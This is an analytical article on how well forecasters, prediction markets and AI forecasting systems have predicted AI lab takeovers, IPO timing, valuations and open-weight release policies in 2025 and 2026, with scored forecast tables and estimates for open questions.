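Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts in that test date from 2024, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now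 beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The best AI forecasting systems break a question into parts, search for recent information, and combine forecasts from several models. Developers can also test these systems on past events by giving them information saved from before those events, which wouldn't work with a person who remembers the outcome. The test is valid only if the models haven't learned the outcome some other way.

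The biggest advantage of using AI to forecast questions about labs is probably speed. An AI can do a skilled person's week of research in half an hour and base almost every step on explicit historical rates, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company. It could list every independent lab since 2020 and what happened to each, which is the tedious part of estimating how often labs are absorbed. The author also warns that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

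The choice of AI system matters a great deal. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence of how well people or AI systems can forecast whether a lab will be independent in two years.

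A simple test of an AI forecaster is to ask it in two separate sessions for the chance that a lab will be absorbed, counting licence-and-hire deals as absorption only in the second. If the two answers are nearly the same, the forecasts probably don't depend enough on the question's rules.

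## How accurate have past forecasts been?

In 2025 and 2026, forecasters mostly expected more takeovers of AI companies than happened, and expected labs to go public sooner than they did. Forecasts about release policy are harder to check because few included both a probability and a deadline.

### Takeovers in 2025

Manifold's traders estimated the chance that each of 20 AI companies would be bought for more than $1 billion in 2025. On 17 January, they gave Stability AI, which makes image models, a 35% chance, the chip maker Groq 33% and Anthropic 10%. The 20 probabilities added up to about four, which is the number of purchases the traders expected.

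At most one of the acquisitions happened. On Christmas Eve, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and top engineers. Nvidia didn't disclose a price, but investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier, according to *These 8 big deals defined the year in artificial intelligence*. The market's rules include the line "weird non-standard acquisitions count", so the deal probably qualifies, although Groq continued as a separate company.

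| Prices on | Groq | Purchases expected | Average Brier score if Groq counts | Average if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | 33% | 4.0 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| 13 September 2025 | 16% | 2.6 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| 15 December 2025 | 4% | 0.7 | 0.048 | 0.002 |

If Groq counts, the average score improved during the year even though traders' forecasts for Groq got steadily worse. By December, Manifold's prices for the other companies had fallen enough to outweigh the error on Groq. A good average can therefore hide a bad error on the one event that mattered. A forecast of 5% for every company in January would have scored 0.048 and beaten the traders, though only hindsight shows that 5% was the right figure.

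The choice of companies was a bigger problem than the prices. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io and Statsig, and Google made its licence-and-hire deal with Windsurf. Meta bought Manus, which makes AI agents, for $2 billion, according to Augment. All four deals were worth more than $1 billion, but none of the companies was among the 20. A question about how many AI companies would be sold for more than $1 billion would have included them.

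### Lists of likely targets

Journalists and investors often name takeover targets without giving probabilities. Just before the November 2024 US election, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information named Stability AI and Humane, which made a wearable AI device, as likely targets for 2025. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025, while Stability AI stayed independent. One out of two is a good result for takeover tips, but Humane was already in trouble when she named it.

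*The AI unicorns that will soar, stagnate, and fall* (Garfinkle, 2025) collected predictions from Fortune's readers in April 2025 for the next one to five years. Ethan Batraski, a venture capital investor, expected IBM or Oracle to buy Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Microsoft to buy the AI search company Perplexity. Both predictions have until 2030 to come true.

Some of the readers' reasoning can already be checked. Umesh Padval, another investor, thought Mistral might struggle because Meta, with Llama, and a few other companies would dominate its market. Within a year, Llama had lost most of its share of newly adapted models, and Meta had launched a flagship without open weights. Mistral may still struggle, but for a different reason.

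Garfinkle's second list, *The AI startups founders and VCs say could be acquisition targets*, came out on the day of the Groq deal. Founders and investors suggested about a dozen companies that a technology giant should buy in 2026, including the self-driving company Wayve and the coding start-up Factory. They didn't mention xAI, which merged with SpaceX about six weeks later, or Hugging Face, which Nvidia reportedly agreed to buy in August. The investor who suggested Wayve worked for a firm that owned part of it.

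These people were answering a question about which purchases would be sensible, not which would happen. They gave no probabilities, so a purchase of one or two companies on the list would tell us little about the forecasters' skill. Fortune (2026) likewise reported in January that people increasingly saw the chip maker Cerebras as a takeover target, but Cerebras sold shares to the public in May instead.

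### Could a lab stay independent?

Before GPT-5 came out, some commentators thought an independent lab would find it very hard to raise $100 billion for a training run. A partnership with a large company might provide the money and leave the lab largely independent, but this seemed less likely the more money was involved. If one expensive model disappointed, investors might leave, and the lab would probably have to close or sell itself. These commentators considered a takeover by a large technology company the most likely outcome.

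Anthropic has since raised $107.3 billion in its stock-market listing without giving up control. Nobody is known to have spent $100 billion on one training run, so the argument hasn't been tested at that scale. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on all its computing in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times. The argument was partly right, because both Anthropic and OpenAI took a great deal of money from cloud companies. But it left out public investors and assumed that revenue would grow slowly.

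The labs made the second mistake too. In January 2026, Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. According to WGCU, Anthropic then reported $1.6 billion of adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, and Anthropic made a small operating loss in the next quarter, but it was already far ahead of its plan.

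A Metaculus question by dschwarz and colleagues measured industry concentration by asking how many leading AI labs there would be at the end of 2025. In November of that year, the estimate was six. That is reasonable if we count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese lab, but a stricter limit on how far behind a leading lab can be would exclude some of them. The number of labs is also a poor measure of who owns them. It stayed the same when xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, although xAI was no longer independent.

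### When labs would go public

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was preparing to go public in the fourth quarter, according to The Decoder. It also reported that OpenAI's executives feared Anthropic would go public first, which turned out to be a more accurate forecast than the fourth-quarter date.

Traders grew more confident that OpenAI would go public in 2026, then less so. In early February, Octagon AI reported a market price of 59% for OpenAI announcing an IPO before 2027. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) tracked later odds. On 2 June, Kalshi gave an 86% chance that OpenAI would confirm a listing by the end of the year, and Polymarket gave a 71% chance that its shares would be trading. By 24 June, these had fallen to 64% and 53%.

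Kalshi's traders also gave OpenAI an 84% chance of going public before Anthropic (*4 IPO odds for OpenAI watchers*, 2026). On 29 June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) covered reports that Sam Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. By August, Polymarket gave about an 80% chance that OpenAI would not list in 2026. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing.

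Traders may have read too much into confidential filings, which a company can make without committing to a listing date. SpaceX filed confidentially on 1 April and listed 72 days later. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June and listed 171 days later. OpenAI filed around the same time as Anthropic and still hasn't listed. Public documents were a much better sign that a listing was near. SpaceX's odds of listing by the end of June didn't move on the day of its confidential filing, but rose from the high 70s to over 90% on 15 May, after reports of its timetable and ticker symbol. They reached about 97% five days later, when it filed publicly.

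Anthropic's timetable slipped too. In September, the Financial Times reported that its shares could start trading late that month or in early October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Morgan Stanley And Goldman Sachs For Key Roles*. Trading began on 19 November. In June, Kalshi's price implied a 60% chance that Anthropic would confirm a listing by 30 September, while Polymarket's implied a 21% chance that its shares would be trading by then. These prices were hard to reconcile, because a company normally confirms a listing only a day or two before trading begins. Polymarket's was closer to the outcome.

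### What Anthropic would be worth

In August, investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of at least $2 trillion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO*, 2026). In September, futures on a cryptocurrency exchange implied about $2.15 trillion, down from a peak near $2.36 trillion (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic’s value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom*). In October, an early backer predicted $2.4 trillion (Tully, *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX*, 2026).

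Anthropic's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the $2 trillion estimate was a third too high. Many of the people making such estimates already owned shares and had a reason to talk up the price. At the end of October, after Anthropic had published its accounts, Channel NewsAsia's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* gave a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and the bottom of that range was right.

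It isn't clear which forecast was right, because Anthropic's IPO valuation depends on the share price and on which shares we count. On 4 November, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66% chance to a value between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The table shows the probability they had given to the range containing each possible valuation.

| Share price used | Existing shares only | Including options and similar rights |
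|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | $1.1 trillion (1.5%) | About $1.5 trillion (6.5% or 66%, as it falls on a boundary) |
| First day's close, $97.17 | $1.3 trillion (6.5%) | $1.8 trillion (18%) |

At the opening price of $111.50, Anthropic was worth $2 trillion for part of the morning if we include options. An investor who had predicted "$2 trillion" without specifying how to measure it could have claimed to be right during that time.

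### Predictions about openness

OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. OpenAI did publish less, but apparently mainly because of competition. Forecasters who believed the charter would have watched for dangerous models rather than for rivals and revenue.

*Multimodal Deep Learning*, a 2023 textbook, predicted that the industry's move towards closed models would not reverse. This has held for the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it looks wrong for the industry as a whole. OpenAI released open-weight models again in 2025, and Meta did so in August 2026, four months after launching its first model without open weights.

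The evidence so far is against the theory that Chinese labs will stop releasing weights once they catch up, since Moonshot kept releasing weights as it narrowed the gap. But the theory has no date attached, so it could still prove correct.

Metaculus did set a date when it asked whether three labs would have merge-and-assist clauses, promises to stop competing with a rival and help it, on 1 January 2025. The forecasters on jleibowich and will_aldred's question did well, with a community baseline score of 86.3. On a yes-or-no question this score is

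100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability given to what happened, averaged over the life of the question. A forecaster who always says 50% gets zero, and one who is always certain and right gets 100. A score of 86.3 corresponds to giving the right answer about 91% throughout. But OpenAI already had its clause when the question opened in September 2023, and the other two labs had none, so forecasters only had to expect nothing to change. The question didn't test whether they could predict that OpenAI would act on the clause.

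Companies' own short-term promises have a better record. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on the deadline it had set, and Meta published Muse Spark 1.2's weights about two months after promising to. Both companies had already built the models when they made these promises. Google missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it was still developing. A promise to release a finished model therefore deserves much more trust than a release date for an unfinished one.

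### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, paid Metaculus to run a larger test, with 111 questions on AI progress and prizes for accuracy. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared the community's final forecasts with those answers.

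Most answers were numbers rather than yes or no, so Prieto used a log score, which is positive when a forecast gave the true value more probability than an even spread over the whole range would have. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. The forecasters did better than chance but much worse than usual, perhaps because the questions were harder.

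AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of new papers grew more slowly than expected. Forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but not by enough to rule out chance. When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high, and the true value fell below the forecaster's tenth percentile more often than between the tenth and the fiftieth.

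Accuracy didn't seem to depend on how far ahead people were forecasting. This is weak evidence about longer forecasts, because Prieto measured the horizon from a question's close to its resolution and mostly compared horizons under a year with ones of about two years. Forecasts weren't more accurate on questions with more forecasters, though every question had at least 25.

None of the four subjects covered what companies would do. The closest were market values, which don't show who controls a firm, and counts of papers in whole research fields, which don't show what any one lab withholds. A forecaster can't assume that Metaculus is as good at predicting a chief executive's decisions as it is at predicting benchmark scores.

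### Ten scored forecasts

Kalshi, Manifold and Polymarket provide enough dated prices to score a few ownership forecasts. OpenAI could in theory still go public in 2026, but the table counts this as a no.

| Event | Price taken from | Date | Chance given | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bought for over $1 billion in 2025 | Manifold | 17 January 2025 | 10% | No | 0.010 |
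| Groq bought for over $1 billion in 2025 | Manifold | 17 January 2025 | 33% | Yes, if the licence deal counts | 0.449 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic merge by end of 2025 | Manifold | 2 November 2025 | 1% | No | 0.000 |
| OpenAI announces a listing in 2026 | Octagon AI | Early February 2026 | 59% | No | 0.348 |
| SpaceX trades by 30 June 2026 | Kalshi and Polymarket | 1 April 2026 | 73% | Yes | 0.073 |
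| OpenAI goes public before Anthropic | Kalshi | June 2026 | 84% | No | 0.706 |
| OpenAI trades by end of 2026 | Polymarket | 24 June 2026 | 53% | No | 0.281 |
| Anthropic trades by 30 September 2026 | Polymarket | 24 June 2026 | 21% | No | 0.044 |
| Anthropic trades by end of 2026 | Polymarket | 24 June 2026 | 74% | Yes | 0.068 |
| OpenAI lists in 2026 | Polymarket | August 2026 | 20% | No | 0.040 |

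The average Brier score is 0.20, not much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Without the forecast that OpenAI would beat Anthropic, it falls to 0.15. The set is far too small and selective to rank the methods or the platforms. Seven of the ten forecasts concern the same three listings, so one surprise at OpenAI worsens several scores. None concerns a lab's release policy. All ten are market prices, and there are no other forecasts to compare them with, such as ones made from base rates at the time.

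### Mistakes that recur

Forecasters have often assumed that companies would meet their planned dates. OpenAI's fourth-quarter listing, Anthropic's October listing and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro all came later than planned or haven't come yet. Delays are more common than early arrivals because a problem with any one of many steps can delay a listing or launch. So it seems wise to set a forecast's median date later than the reported date, by a few months for a listing.

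People also tend to overestimate how many deals there will be and underestimate how fast the business and the technology will grow. Manifold's traders expected four acquisitions, but at most one happened. Anthropic's finances improved faster than the company had planned, and AI did better on benchmarks than Metaculus forecasters expected. These errors may be connected, since a lab whose revenue grows faster than expected has less need of a buyer.

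Forecasters, and often the people who write the question rules, imagine deals in familiar forms, such as one company buying another. Manifold's market on Apple buying an AI company by the middle of 2026 excluded deals that hire a company's leaders without buying it, so a deal like Groq's would not have counted. xAI and SpaceX merged in February 2026, but the creator of a Manifold question on whether xAI would go public did not explain until 22 May that a SpaceX listing would count if the companies merged. SpaceX listed three weeks later.

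### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts about the labs' future ownership have not yet resolved. The last column of the table shows the published odds, adjusted by judgement for past errors and recent news.

| Event | Published odds | Date of odds | Reasonable estimate in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta merge by end of 2027 | 9% (Manifold) | 14 December 2025 | 1% |
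| OpenAI announces a listing by June 2027 | 28% (Kalshi) | 25 November 2026 | 25% |
| OpenAI announces a listing by October 2027 | 50% (Kalshi) | 25 November 2026 | 45% |
| OpenAI acts on its promise to assist a rival before 2031 | 12% (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 4% |

The merger price is nearly a year old and comes from a very small market. Anthropic has since listed with its founders in control, which makes it harder to buy. Competition authorities would probably oppose a merger between any of the other labs.

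OpenAI now aims to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said only that it would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). Traders think OpenAI is more likely than not to miss its new target, which suggests they have learned from this year's delays.

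At the start of November, the chance of an OpenAI IPO announcement by June was over 50%, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026), which linked its later fall to Anthropic's weak share price after its debut. Anthropic's shares have since recovered to more than $110, which should help OpenAI. But OpenAI's revenue is well below its internal plan, and it has struggled to raise even $20 billion privately (Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026)). If the chance of an announcement keeps rising with the deadline at the rate Kalshi's prices imply between June and October, it reaches about 60% by the end of 2027, but 55% seems fairer because the IPO could be delayed again.

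Forecasters also disagree about whether new labs will join the leaders. In November 2025, Metaculus gave a 45% chance that, before 2030, two or three new labs would become leading labs within two years of their founding, and a 41% chance that at most one would. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* is more pessimistic about six recent start-ups. It defines a frontier model as one in the top five of a recognised index or, if the lab hasn't released it, one that experts credibly judge to be as good. Its median forecast is that Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, will have its first frontier model in April 2031, and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop will have its first in January 2038.

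The ranges are very wide, from November 2027 to July 2039 for Safe Superintelligence, and Metaculus may be counting labs that the other forecast leaves out. Some early evidence supports pessimism, though. Reflection AI, one of the six, released its first open-weight model on 16 October 2026. It scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, when fifth place required 54.
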